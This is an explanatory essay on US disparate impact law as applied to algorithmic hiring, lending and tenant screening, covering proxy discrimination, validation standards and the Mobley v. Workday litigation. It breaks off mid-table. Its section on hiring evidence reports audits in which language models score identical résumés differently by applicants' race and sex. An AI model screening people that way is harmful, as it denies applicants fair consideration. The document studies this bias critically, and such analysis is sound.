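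The model predicts the share of good ratings in each row without estimating anyone's race. If the company interviews applicants whose predicted chance of a good rating is above 50%, and the applicants resemble the staff, it will interview 86% of white applicants and 14% of Black applicants. With race left in the data, those figures would have been 100% and 0%. A real résumé also contains information about ability, which would reduce this disparity. Deleting postcode as well as race would not eliminate it, because the last employer alone identifies race correctly for 80% of the staff.

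Other features can reveal a deleted trait such as race, but how much they reveal depends on the data. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, a study of health records, found that race was hard to infer from a patient's electronic record, and that adding more of the record helped little. A company should therefore test how well its own features predict a protected trait.

### Proxy discrimination and the input fallacy

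Law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) define proxy discrimination more narrowly than disparate impact. Under their definition, a neutral feature must disproportionately harm a protected group, and it must be useful to the firm at least partly because it correlates with the protected trait. *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince 2020) gives the example of a car insurer that considers whether customers shop at a men's clothing store. Shopping there helps predict claims because it reveals the customers' sex, not because it affects their driving.

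The postcodes in the table work the same way. Good ratings are equally common in the East and the West among Black employees, and also among white employees, so postcode helps predict ratings only because it reveals race. Commuting distance could be different, because if long journeys make people quit, distance will predict quitting within each group. Using it might then have a disparate impact without being proxy discrimination. Many features will both reveal a protected trait and predict the outcome within each group, and measuring how much they do of each requires data on that trait.

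Prince and Schwarcz argue that proxy discrimination will grow as models improve and data sets expand. If a forbidden trait helps predict the target and the data don't directly measure the reason, a good learning procedure will tend to find substitutes for the trait. Adding a more direct measure can reduce the problem. For example, if men make more claims because they drive faster, an insurer that records speed would find a customer's choice of clothing store much less useful as a proxy for sex.

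Gillis (2022, *The Input Fallacy*) criticises fair lending law for trying to control discrimination by restricting a model's inputs. Regulators can exclude protected traits, exclude their proxies, or allow only an approved list of variables. Gillis tested such restrictions in a simulation, and *Fairness in Algorithmic Credit Pricing* (Gillis 2023) describes its design. The simulation used mortgage data from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston and simulated default rates. A model learned from 2,000 past customers and then predicted the default risk of 2,000 new ones.

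Gillis concluded that race can still influence loan prices when it is excluded from a model's inputs, and that including protected traits can reduce disparities. Suppose gaps in employment predict default among men but not among women, whose gaps mostly reflect childcare. A model without data on sex will charge women too much for their gaps, while a model with that data can treat the gaps differently. Gillis proposed that regulators examine the prices a model produces rather than its inputs. Because Gillis simulated the default rates, the results show that these effects can occur but not how common they are among real lenders.

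### Three causes of the same gap

Two employers can have identical selection rates for different reasons, and a court may treat those reasons differently.

One cause is measurement error, where the target variable misstates what the employer wants to know, and does so more for one group than another. Biased ratings do this, and so does using length of service to measure productivity. A gap can also arise when the labels are correct but the model predicts less accurately for one group, as with the older employees above. Or the groups may really differ in the outcome. If segregation gives Black employees longer commutes, and long commutes lead people to quit, a model that predicts more resignations among Black employees may be right.

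Barocas and Selbst attribute unequal effects to models that are either "not good enough" or "too good". They think existing law can deal more easily with a faulty model, because the employer has to show that its score predicts something relevant to the job. An accurate model built on proxies may meet that requirement and still exclude a group.

Measurement error is the hardest of these causes to detect. The model in the table predicts managers' ratings correctly on average in every row, so comparing its predictions with those ratings would not reveal the error. The company would need a separate measure of performance, such as output. An employer can detect unequal accuracy more easily, at least among the people it hired, by comparing predictions with results in each group.

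Even a real difference may have an unjust history, as the segregated schooling behind the test scores in *Griggs* shows.

### Evidence from hiring

An, Huang, Lin and Tai tested whether applicants' names affect how language models score résumés (*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025). They had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. They assigned education, experience and skills at random, so any systematic difference between groups came from the names. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points and white women 0.22 points higher than white men, but scored Black men 0.30 points lower. All five models gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

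These differences are small, but they can change who advances when an employer uses a cutoff. At a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores would raise Black women's chances of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and lower Black men's by 1.4. If 35% of white men advance, 36.7% of Black women and 33.6% of Black men would, so Black men's selection rate would be about 0.92 times Black women's. That ratio passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap would be statistically significant in a large applicant pool.

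*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model was given 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a typically Black or typically white name, and was asked whether to offer the applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, selected white names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names. Each later model either had no significant gap or selected Black names more often, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models also selected women more often than men.

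*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that newer models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, rather than simply reproducing the old bias against Black applicants. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that this preference comes from post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, partly to correct biases. But *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) found substantial discrimination in some systems, especially against Black men, in simulated screening with models that retrieve résumés.

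The design of an audit affects the bias it finds. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored women higher, while Gao and colleagues found that it selected men 1.92 points more often. An's team asked the model for a score, Gao's asked for a yes or no, and the two teams used different résumés. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that such design differences can matter about as much as the demographic bias under study. An employer therefore cannot safely assume that a published result applies to its own prompt and applicants.

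Experiments that change only an applicant's name miss much of what disparate impact law covers, because they hold constant the postcode, education and work history through which a neutral model may disadvantage a group. A model could ignore names and still reject far more Black applicants. If it responds to a name, its behaviour looks more like disparate treatment.

Bommasani and colleagues analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all scored by pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But in 136 of the 772 positions with enough data (17.6%), the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Correcting for the number of tests reduced the share to 10.6%. The corresponding share for white applicants was 0.5%.

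About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with an adverse impact on them, even though the games included no questions about race and pymetrics tried to remove disparities from each model. Only 40% of applicants reported their race, so the exact figures are uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predicted job performance, so it is unclear which of the three causes was responsible. The employers' choice of model employees may have contributed, but the selection rates alone are not enough to establish whether it did.

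### Evidence from lending

Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace examined mortgages with government-backed guarantees in one of two 2022 studies that shaped the early debate about algorithmic lending. The guarantor of these loans bears the risk of default and charges for it on a set schedule, so further differences in interest rates should not reflect the borrower's risk. Latino and Black borrowers still paid about five to eight basis points (0.05 to 0.08 percentage points) more on home-purchase loans, or roughly $150 to $240 a year on a $300,000 loan, according to Kim and Eisler (2026) in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*. Gaps also existed among lenders that used algorithms, according to the review of this research in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026).

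Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and Walther found that replacing a traditional model for predicting mortgage default with machine learning made predictions more accurate but increased disparities between racial groups, because some groups gained more than others from the improvement. Aldridge and Krawciw report that the main reason was the new model's greater flexibility in fitting the data, rather than its use of inputs that resembled race. Disparities can therefore grow even when a model doesn't infer a deleted trait from other inputs.

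Later work found that prediction errors can also favour a disadvantaged group. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 personal loans that an online platform made in 2019. It compared the annual return on loans to each group rather than approval rates, which can differ because applicants' creditworthiness differs. If a lender prices risk accurately, these returns should be similar, and an unusually high return suggests that the lender charged the group too much.

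Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. The lender had not planned this pattern, since it aimed for higher returns on riskier loans and its targets for Black borrowers and for men were among the highest. Black borrowers and men therefore got relatively cheap credit for their risk, while women paid too much for theirs.

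The lender withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same features, without race or sex. The model underestimated Black borrowers' risk and overestimated women's. The data come from one platform and cover only people who received loans, with sex estimated from names and race from names and addresses. The findings still support Gillis's point that a model can make systematic errors about a group because it lacks data on the protected trait. Adding race and sex corrected the errors, though Coots and colleagues say a lender would break fair lending law by doing so. More accurate pricing would also help women and hurt Black borrowers.

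## Which practice is challenged, and who is liable for it?

A gap in selection rates does not by itself make anyone liable. The plaintiff must name a practice, show that it caused the gap, and sue someone the statute holds responsible for the practice. At Dan River this was simple, because one company chose the tests, set the passing marks and did the hiring. Today a software company may build the model, an employer may set the cutoff, and a recruiter may choose from the resulting list.

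### When discretion is the practice

Clara Watson, a Black teller at a Texas bank, applied for promotion four times, and white supervisors turned her down each time. The bank had no formal criteria and relied on the supervisors' judgment. The appeals court thought Watson could challenge such a system only as disparate treatment, which requires proof of intent. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that subjective decisions can also have an unlawful disparate impact. Justice O'Connor reasoned that an employer could otherwise escape *Griggs* by adding an interview to its test.

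O'Connor and three other justices also wanted plaintiffs to isolate the specific practice that caused a disparity. Justice Blackmun warned that this requirement must not protect an employer whose process is so poorly defined that nobody can connect any one criterion with the result. Congress addressed both concerns in the 1991 Act, which requires plaintiffs to name a particular practice unless the elements of the employer's decision process cannot be separated.

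*Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011) made it much harder to challenge managers' discretion on a large scale. The plaintiffs wanted to represent about 1.5 million women who had worked at Wal-Mart, where local managers had wide discretion over pay and promotion. Women held about 70% of the hourly jobs but only a third of the management jobs. By five votes to four, the Court held that the women's claims had too little in common for a class action. Justice Scalia reasoned that thousands of managers had made these decisions for their own reasons, and that a few stores could account for a regional or national gap. He accepted *Watson*'s holding that discretion can support an impact claim, but not that every woman at the company shared such a claim. He said a class action would be appropriate if an employer gave all its applicants the same biased test.

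Housing plaintiffs also have to identify a policy. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a Dallas non-profit complained that Texas officials gave too many tax credits for low-income housing to projects in Black neighbourhoods and too few to projects in white suburbs. Officials had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units for non-elderly tenants in areas where less than 10% of residents were white, compared with 37.4% in areas that were at least 90% white. Justice Kennedy called the required link between policy and disparity "robust causality". He feared that without it, defendants might adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits, which would raise constitutional questions. When the case returned to the trial judge, the non-profit lost because it had challenged officials' use of discretion without identifying a specific policy.

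### One feature, the whole model or the cutoff

Plaintiffs challenging a scoring system have several possible targets. The narrowest is a single input feature, such as postcode. It resembles Duke Power's diploma rule, but its effect is harder to measure. In the earlier example, a model trained on postcode and last employer selected Black applicants at 0.16 times the rate for white applicants. If the company drops postcode and retrains the model, it interviews 80% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, and the ratio rises only to 0.25. If it drops last employer instead, the rates become 70% and 10%, and the ratio falls to 0.14. Tested one at a time, neither feature seems to explain much of the gap, but if the company drops both, the model gives everyone the same score and the gap disappears.

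The exception for inseparable elements suits this situation. A memorandum that Congress designated as the Act's legislative history on the subject cites *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), which concerned Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards. The height rule alone would have excluded about 33% of American women and the weight rule about 22%. Together they would have excluded about 41%, less than the sum of the two, because many women fell below both limits. Under the memorandum, courts may analyse the two rules as one practice because the state used both to measure strength.

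Features that feed a single score fit that description at least as well. The plaintiff still has to prove that they are inseparable, and a defendant can reply that it is easy to remove a feature and rerun the model. But the result depends on which other features remain, as the postcode example shows.

Challenging the score itself seems simpler. The workers in *Griggs* did not have to show which questions on the Wonderlic test produced the racial gap, and the challenged practice in *Teal* was Connecticut's whole written test. A model that combines many features into one number is much like these tests.

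However, a score excludes nobody until someone sets a cutoff. In another earlier example, raising the cutoff from 30% to 50% shut out all the women without affecting the men. If a vendor built that model and an employer chose the 50% cutoff, the employer's choice is the more obvious cause of the harm to women. Employers may also decide whether to turn a tool on, which job requirements to enter and which current employees to train the model on. A plaintiff who sues the vendor will want to challenge the model, and the vendor will want to blame the employer's settings. Neither argument protects the employer much, because employers are liable for the selection methods they use even if another company designed them.

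### Workday as an employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main test of whether the vendor is liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, holds a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software and been rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his complaint in January 2024 because it did not show why employment law covered Workday, but let him amend it.

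The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed part of Mobley's amended complaint against Workday to proceed. The federal employment statutes apply to employers and employment agencies. Judge Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency, because agencies find workers for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin concluded that a company is liable in its own right as an agent when employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants.

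Workday argued that the phrase only makes employers liable for their agents' actions. It raised the point too late, but Lin considered it anyway and rejected it. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, had held that individual supervisors are not liable as agents, partly because Congress exempted small employers with limited resources. Lin saw no reason to extend that protection to a large company that its customers do not closely control.

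Lin also distinguished Workday from companies that sell ordinary office software. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its product plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, recommend some applicants and reject others.

One of Lin's arguments is weaker for disparate impact than for intentional discrimination. She imagined a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who buy it. The employers would lack intent, so nobody would be liable unless the vendor was liable as an agent. Disparate impact law doesn't have this gap, because employers are liable for a tool's unjustified effects even if they don't know about them. The words "any agent" support the ruling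 better, as does her point that an outside firm doing the same screening by hand would be covered.

Lin ruled only that Mobley's allegations, if true, would state a claim. Mobley challenged Workday's use of algorithmic tools to screen applicants. Workday replied that the tools varied between employers, but Lin found it plausible that they shared a discriminatory component, because employers in many industries had rejected Mobley. To show a disparity, Mobley relied on his unbroken run of rejections and on allegations that Workday's training data were biased. To show causation, he pointed to the timing of the rejections. He had applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., which suggested that no person had read his application.

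Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed. He argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but under Ninth Circuit precedent, knowing that a policy harms a group is not the same as intending the harm. Lin said Mobley could ask to restore those claims if he found evidence of intent.

### The "unified policy" ruling

In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join his age claim. Age discrimination plaintiffs can sue together in a collective action, which each person must choose to join. At the preliminary stage, the plaintiffs need only make substantial allegations that they are in a similar position, and if they succeed, the only consequence is that potential members receive notice of the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called this standard a low bar and noted that the EEOC had backed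 Mobley earlier in the case.

The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) defines this phrase. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, and the result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire. Workday must also have passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

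Workday objected that it made no recommendations. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if a recruiter made the final decision. She left the parties to work out whether "good" or "fair" would count too.

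The larger dispute was over whether the applicants had all faced the same practice. Lin held that Mobley had alleged a unified policy, the use of Workday's AI recommendation system. The answer to whether that system disadvantages people over 40 is the same for every applicant. She noted that a policy's effects vary by region or division in nearly every large disparate impact case, and reasoned that this variation does not defeat a claim if statistics prove a net effect. Differences in the applicants' qualifications did not matter at this stage because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. They could matter later, when the court considers damages.

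Her point about variation depends on a single policy, and Workday disputes that there is one. One vendor's tools can vary a good deal. Bommasani and colleagues found that pymetrics' software had an adverse impact on Black applicants in some positions but not in most. Each pymetrics client had its own model, so a court would have to decide whether the practice was the common method or each finished model. In Workday's case, Lin postponed this issue until the parties had gathered evidence. She wrote that if an employer chose all the criteria itself, Workday would be no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet program.

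Workday also objected to the size of the collective, saying that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period and that the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that an allegation of widespread discrimination was no reason to deny people notice of the case. In July 2025 she extended the collective to applicants scored by HiredScore, a product Workday had bought from another company. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Workday argued that HiredScore was separate and used different algorithms, but Lin again put off that question.

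An age claim also has weaknesses that a race claim would not have. Congress put the exception for inseparable elements in Title VII but not in the age statute. In *Smith v. City of Jackson*, the older police officers lost because they challenged a pay plan in general without identifying the specific part that harmed them. Appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that only employees, not job applicants, can bring impact claims under the age statute. Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If the Ninth Circuit sides with the other appeals courts, the age collective will have no claim left.

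### The 2026 rulings

Mobley's first attempt to use California's employment law had failed in 2024. He accused Workday of helping its customers discriminate but did not name any customer that had done so. In November 2025 he asked to add three plaintiffs, sex discrimination claims and new claims under the California law. Lin accepted the additions but dismissed the California claims in March 2026 because the complaint did not connect the alleged discrimination to the state. According to HR Dive (2026), the plaintiffs responded by alleging that Workday designed, maintained and controlled its tools from its California headquarters.

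That was enough for the claims to survive on 22 June 2026. Workday argued that its liability should depend on whether its customers had broken the law. Lin disagreed, relying on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision about companies that do medical screening for employers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a business acting as an employer's agent is directly liable in California for its own part in the regulated activity. The plaintiffs therefore do not have to prove a case against each employer first. Lin also allowed claims by applicants who live in other states, because the alleged misconduct took place in California.

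The same ruling let Jill Hughes, one of the new plaintiffs, pursue a disability claim based on proxies. She alleges that the tools can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. For the same reason, she struck a theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer for using the tools on its own job applicants.

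Workday says publicly that its tools assess only qualifications and that it tests them rigorously to make sure they do not harm protected groups (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). But on 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday did not have to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The plaintiffs therefore have to measure any disparity themselves from other records.

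### The dispute over a class action

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action. They allege that the software learns from employers' existing workforces and so reproduces past bias. Workday denies this. To show the scale of the case, the plaintiffs cited a Workday witness's testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

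These totals are not broken down by race, sex or age, so they are not evidence of a disparity, but they do help in judging Mobley's own record. Employers made about 7.6 offers for every 100 applications. If each of his applications had that chance, independently of the others, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be about 1 in 2,700. If he was applying for competitive jobs with a 2% chance each, that probability would be about 13%. Without the results of similar applicants who are younger, white or not disabled, his rejections are weak evidence about the software.

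Workday answered with two filings on 10 November 2026, both summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposed the class action, and the other asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the disputed decisions. It says the case involves three features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them and trained them on different data, and each customer decides which to switch on and how to configure them.

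Under *Dukes*, much depends on whether these features are more like a common test or like Wal-Mart's managers. Lin quoted Scalia's remark about biased tests in her 2025 ruling, which suggests that she finds the comparison to a test plausible. Workday's account of three products makes it harder to treat the features as one test, but a separate class for each feature would partly answer that objection. The configuration argument is stronger if customers can change how a feature scores people than if they can only turn it on or off. Preliminary certification of the age collective does not settle whether the plaintiffs may bring a class action, which has stricter requirements.

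Workday also disputes the evidence of causation. It says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged contain no ages. It adds that, for most people who joined the collective, there is no evidence that the AI features ever scored them. Their declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not.

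That comparison weakens any inference from rejections alone, since most applications fail with or without AI. It does not rule out a disparate impact, because a tool could shift rejections from one group to another without changing the overall rate. A better test would compare the gap in rejection rates between groups at employers that used a feature with the gap at similar employers that did not, or compare the gap before and after an employer switched the feature on. The missing ages are a serious problem for the age claim. In 2025 Lin suggested using graduation years to work out whom to notify. An expert could try the same method, though some applicants leave those dates out.

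Lin has scheduled a hearing on both motions for 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools have a disparate impact.

### Tenant-screening companies

The Fair Housing Act's ban on making a home unavailable because of race or another protected trait is not limited to landlords. A plaintiff can therefore sue a screening company without proving that it was a landlord's agent, but must still show that the company's own conduct made the home unavailable. In July 2023, two federal judges considered this issue within a week of each other, in cases involving the same company, which had changed its name from CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions to SafeRent Solutions.

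The first case began in Connecticut in 2016, when Carmen Arroyo asked her building's manager to let her son Mikhail move into her apartment. An accident had left him unable to speak or care for himself. The manager refused after CoreLogic's CrimSAFE product reported a disqualifying criminal record. The record was a shoplifting charge that had not led to a conviction, but the report did not give the leasing staff those details. Judge Vanessa Bryant let the case go to trial, then ruled for CoreLogic on the housing claims on 20 July 2023. She found that the manager, not CoreLogic, had chosen which kinds of record to screen for and had decided to refuse him. CoreLogic lost only on a credit-reporting claim about access to Mikhail's file.

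Six days later, Judge Angel Kelley in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the housing discrimination claims against SafeRent in *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a government housing voucher, had lost an apartment because of a low SafeRent score. She and the other plaintiffs alleged that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by relying heavily on credit history and ignoring the vouchers, which pay much of the rent. SafeRent said that landlords made the decisions. Kelley held that the company could still be liable if landlords relied on its scores as the plaintiffs alleged.

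Two differences between the cases help reconcile the rulings. Bryant had heard the evidence at trial, while Kelley had to assume the allegations were true. The products also differed. CrimSAFE sorted criminal records using categories the landlord selected, which makes it more like Lin's spreadsheet. SafeRent itself decided how much each part of an applicant's history counted towards the score.

SafeRent settled Louis's case before trial in 2024 for about $2.3 million, without admitting liability. It also agreed that for five years it would not give landlords scores for applicants who use housing vouchers unless an independent organisation had validated the scoring model.

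## When does prediction justify an unequal effect?

The validation that SafeRent agreed to is evidence that a score measures or predicts what the decision requires. Since *Griggs*, employers have needed such evidence to justify a practice at the second step of a disparate impact claim. Developers build data-driven systems to predict something, so an employer that uses one can usually show a correlation. Whether that correlation justifies the practice depends on what the model predicts and how closely the court examines it.

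### Albemarle and the half-day visit

*Griggs* did not settle what counts as good evidence, because Duke Power had almost none. Albemarle Paper, which ran a mill in North Carolina, had some evidence for its tests. The mill reserved its skilled jobs for white workers until 1964. It then let Black workers transfer if they scored at least 100 on the Beta examination, a nonverbal intelligence test, and 18 on the Wonderlic, but few did. The company had taken the Wonderlic cutoff from national norms without studying its own jobs. Four months before trial, it hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study that company officials carried out.

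The study covered 105 employees in ten job groups. Supervisors ranked the employees in each group, and the psychologist calculated how well the rankings matched the test scores. About half of the correlations were statistically significant, and the trial judge accepted the tests as job related. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). It relied on the EEOC's guidelines of the time and held that an employer must use professionally acceptable methods to show that a test is "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of work behavior".

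The results varied too much to support testing in every skilled job. Among six workers in the wood yard, one form of the Wonderlic matched the rankings perfectly, while another form, supposedly interchangeable with it, had a slightly negative correlation with them. The company had not analysed which skills each job needed, so it could not apply a result from one job to another. It had mostly studied senior jobs, although the tests screened people for junior ones. Some white employees in the senior jobs could not pass the tests. The employees in the study were experienced and all but four were white, whereas applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white.

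The Court also rejected the rankings. Supervisors had to decide which employees "did a better job than the person they were rating against", even when the two held different jobs, and nobody could tell what the supervisors had considered. The EEOC's guidelines called for employers to check such ratings for bias. According to the guidelines, minority employees might get low ratings even from unprejudiced supervisors, for example because newcomers have had less chance to learn the job.

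Courts have not always been so demanding. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted a test for police recruits because its scores predicted performance in the training course. Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC that lower courts differ widely, and that some skip formal validation and rely on common sense. The meaning of "necessity" is also unsettled. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes a long debate between those who would count any policy that raises profits as necessary and those who doubt that a policy is necessary if a competitive firm could survive without it. The Justice Department's 2026 reading is close to the more lenient view, since it requires only a rational purpose.

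An employer still risks liability if it has no evidence that a test with an unequal effect is related to the job. In 2021 the EEOC won relief for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test it could not connect to the job, according to *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), by the agency's former chair. Many of the women had already driven trucks successfully.

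### Three ways to validate a score

The Uniform Guidelines accept three kinds of validity study, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *General standards for validity studies* (2008) lists:

- **Content validation** shows that the test is a representative sample of the job, such as a typing test for a typist.
- **Criterion validation** shows that scores are statistically related to a measure of job performance, called the criterion, such as sales or supervisors' ratings.
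- **Construct validation** concerns a trait, such as patience in a call-centre worker. The employer must show that the score measures the trait and that the trait matters for important parts of the job. The agencies called this an "extensive and arduous effort" in their *Technical standards for construct validity studies*.

A model trained on past records seldom measures performance on a sample of the work itself, so Barocas and Selbst expect employers to rely on criterion or construct validation. Criterion validation is easier, especially if the employer uses the model's target variable as the criterion.

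A criterion study produces a validity coefficient, a correlation that ranges from −1 to 1. Albemarle's psychologist used the phi coefficient (φ), which measures the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Suppose an employer tests 200 employees and compares their scores with their performance.

| | Good performance | Poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Above the cutoff | a = 60 | b = 40 |
| Below the cutoff | c = 40 | d = 60 |

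φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] = 2,000 / 10,000 = 0.2

Because the rows and columns each add up to 100, φ is also the gap between the two success rates, 60% and 40%. If applicants resemble these employees, 60 of every 100 people the employer hires with the test will perform well, compared with 50 if it picks at random. But 40 of every 100 people it rejects would also have performed well. The coefficient measures how useful the test is to the employer but not which groups the test excludes.

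Under the Guidelines, a score generally counts as related to the criterion if the relationship is statistically significant at the 0.05 level, or about two standard deviations. For φ the calculation is simple:

z = φ√n = 0.2 × √200 = 2.8

With only 50 employees, z would be 1.4, and the same test would fail. With 100,000 records, a coefficient of 0.0063 is enough to reach two standard deviations. High scorers would then succeed 50.3% of the time and low scorers 49.7%, so the score would pass despite being almost useless to the employer. The Guidelines set no minimum coefficient but call for close review when a large study finds a low coefficient and the adverse impact is large. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, an article in the *South Carolina Law Review*, proposes that courts replace significance tests with a flexible test of reasonableness and ask whether a tool is based on the job's essential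 and important functions.

### Why most models may pass

Barocas and Selbst concluded in 2016 that Title VII "would appear to bless" the use of predictive models, unless plaintiffs have a practical way to show that the correlations are spurious. On their account, a court first considers whether the trait the employer wants is related to the job. An employer can lose at this point, for example by screening out people who seem to have a criminal record when a record is irrelevant to the work. If the trait is related to the job, the court then considers whether the model predicts it. Developers design models to do that, so an accurate model would pass.

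Barocas and Selbst doubt that courts would catch many faulty models, though such models should be harder to justify. The law doesn't require perfect predictions, and a model trained on biased records will still perform well on standard validity tests. A plaintiff could propose a corrected model as an alternative practice, but would first have to find the fault. An employer that bought the software could then reply that it had no way to correct it. Barocas and Selbst think faulty models would be reliably excluded only under a much stricter rule, which would allow a test only if it measured a true minimum requirement of the job. They don't recommend this rule, because it would nearly end data mining in hiring.

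This argument is convincing for an accurate model with a sound target. *Albemarle* is evidence against it for other models, since the company had many significant correlations and still lost. A vendor with 100,000 records could avoid some of Albemarle's mistakes, such as validating a test for a job on six people, but more records would not fix vague ratings.

### Is a correlation enough?

*Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (Kim, 2017) argues that asking whether a data-mined model correlates with job performance is a tautology, because developers make such models by searching for correlations. Older tests at least started from a theory about the abilities a job needed. Data mining has linked installing one's own web browser to staying longer in a job, and "liking" curly fries on Facebook to higher intelligence. Without knowing why these patterns exist, an employer can't tell whether they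 are coincidences. Courts usually defer to employers about which abilities matter, but Kim sees no reason to defer to an employer that merely accepted what the software found.

"Tautology" is slightly too strong, because a pattern in old records may not hold for new people. A model can therefore fail when an employer tests it on people whose records the developers didn't use. But passing that test shows only that the pattern is stable, and the pattern may still have nothing to do with the work.

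Kim reads section 703(a)(2) of Title VII as a direct ban on "classification bias", meaning the use of schemes that sort or score workers in ways that worsen inequality between protected groups. The section forbids employers to "limit, segregate, or classify" workers in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of race, sex or another protected trait, and lawyers usually treat it as the basis for disparate impact claims. Under Kim's reading, an employer defending a scheme that worsens inequality would have to prove that its model is "statistically valid and substantively meaningful" and rule out distortions from errors, unrepresentative samples and badly chosen variables. It could not defend a model that nobody can interpret, because it would also have to know what the model relies on, so that a court could judge whether relying on it is acceptable.

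Kim puts this burden on employers because plaintiffs would struggle to audit a data set assembled from many sources, even if vendors let them see it. In return, Kim would give employers a reason to examine their tools by restoring the bottom-line defence that the Supreme Court rejected in *Teal*.

Section 703(k) of Title VII is an obstacle to Kim's reading, which treats classification bias as distinct from disparate impact. Since 1991, it has let a plaintiff establish disparate impact "only if" the employer fails to prove job-relatedness or refuses an alternative. A court could easily decide that classification bias is a form of disparate impact and apply the usual defence. Kim would accept the same reforms as changes to disparate impact doctrine, which seems the more likely route. Courts could then achieve much of what Kim wants by reading "job related" to require more than a correlation.

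James Grimmelmann, a law professor, and Daniel Westreich, an epidemiologist, wrote a judgment that does this. *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (Grimmelmann and Westreich, 2017) is the opinion of a fictional court in a city of animals, where the police department's hiring model favours carnivores. Everyone agrees that the department's measure of job performance is sound. Four officers represent the data:

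| Officer | Diet | Model score | Job performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 100 | 50 |
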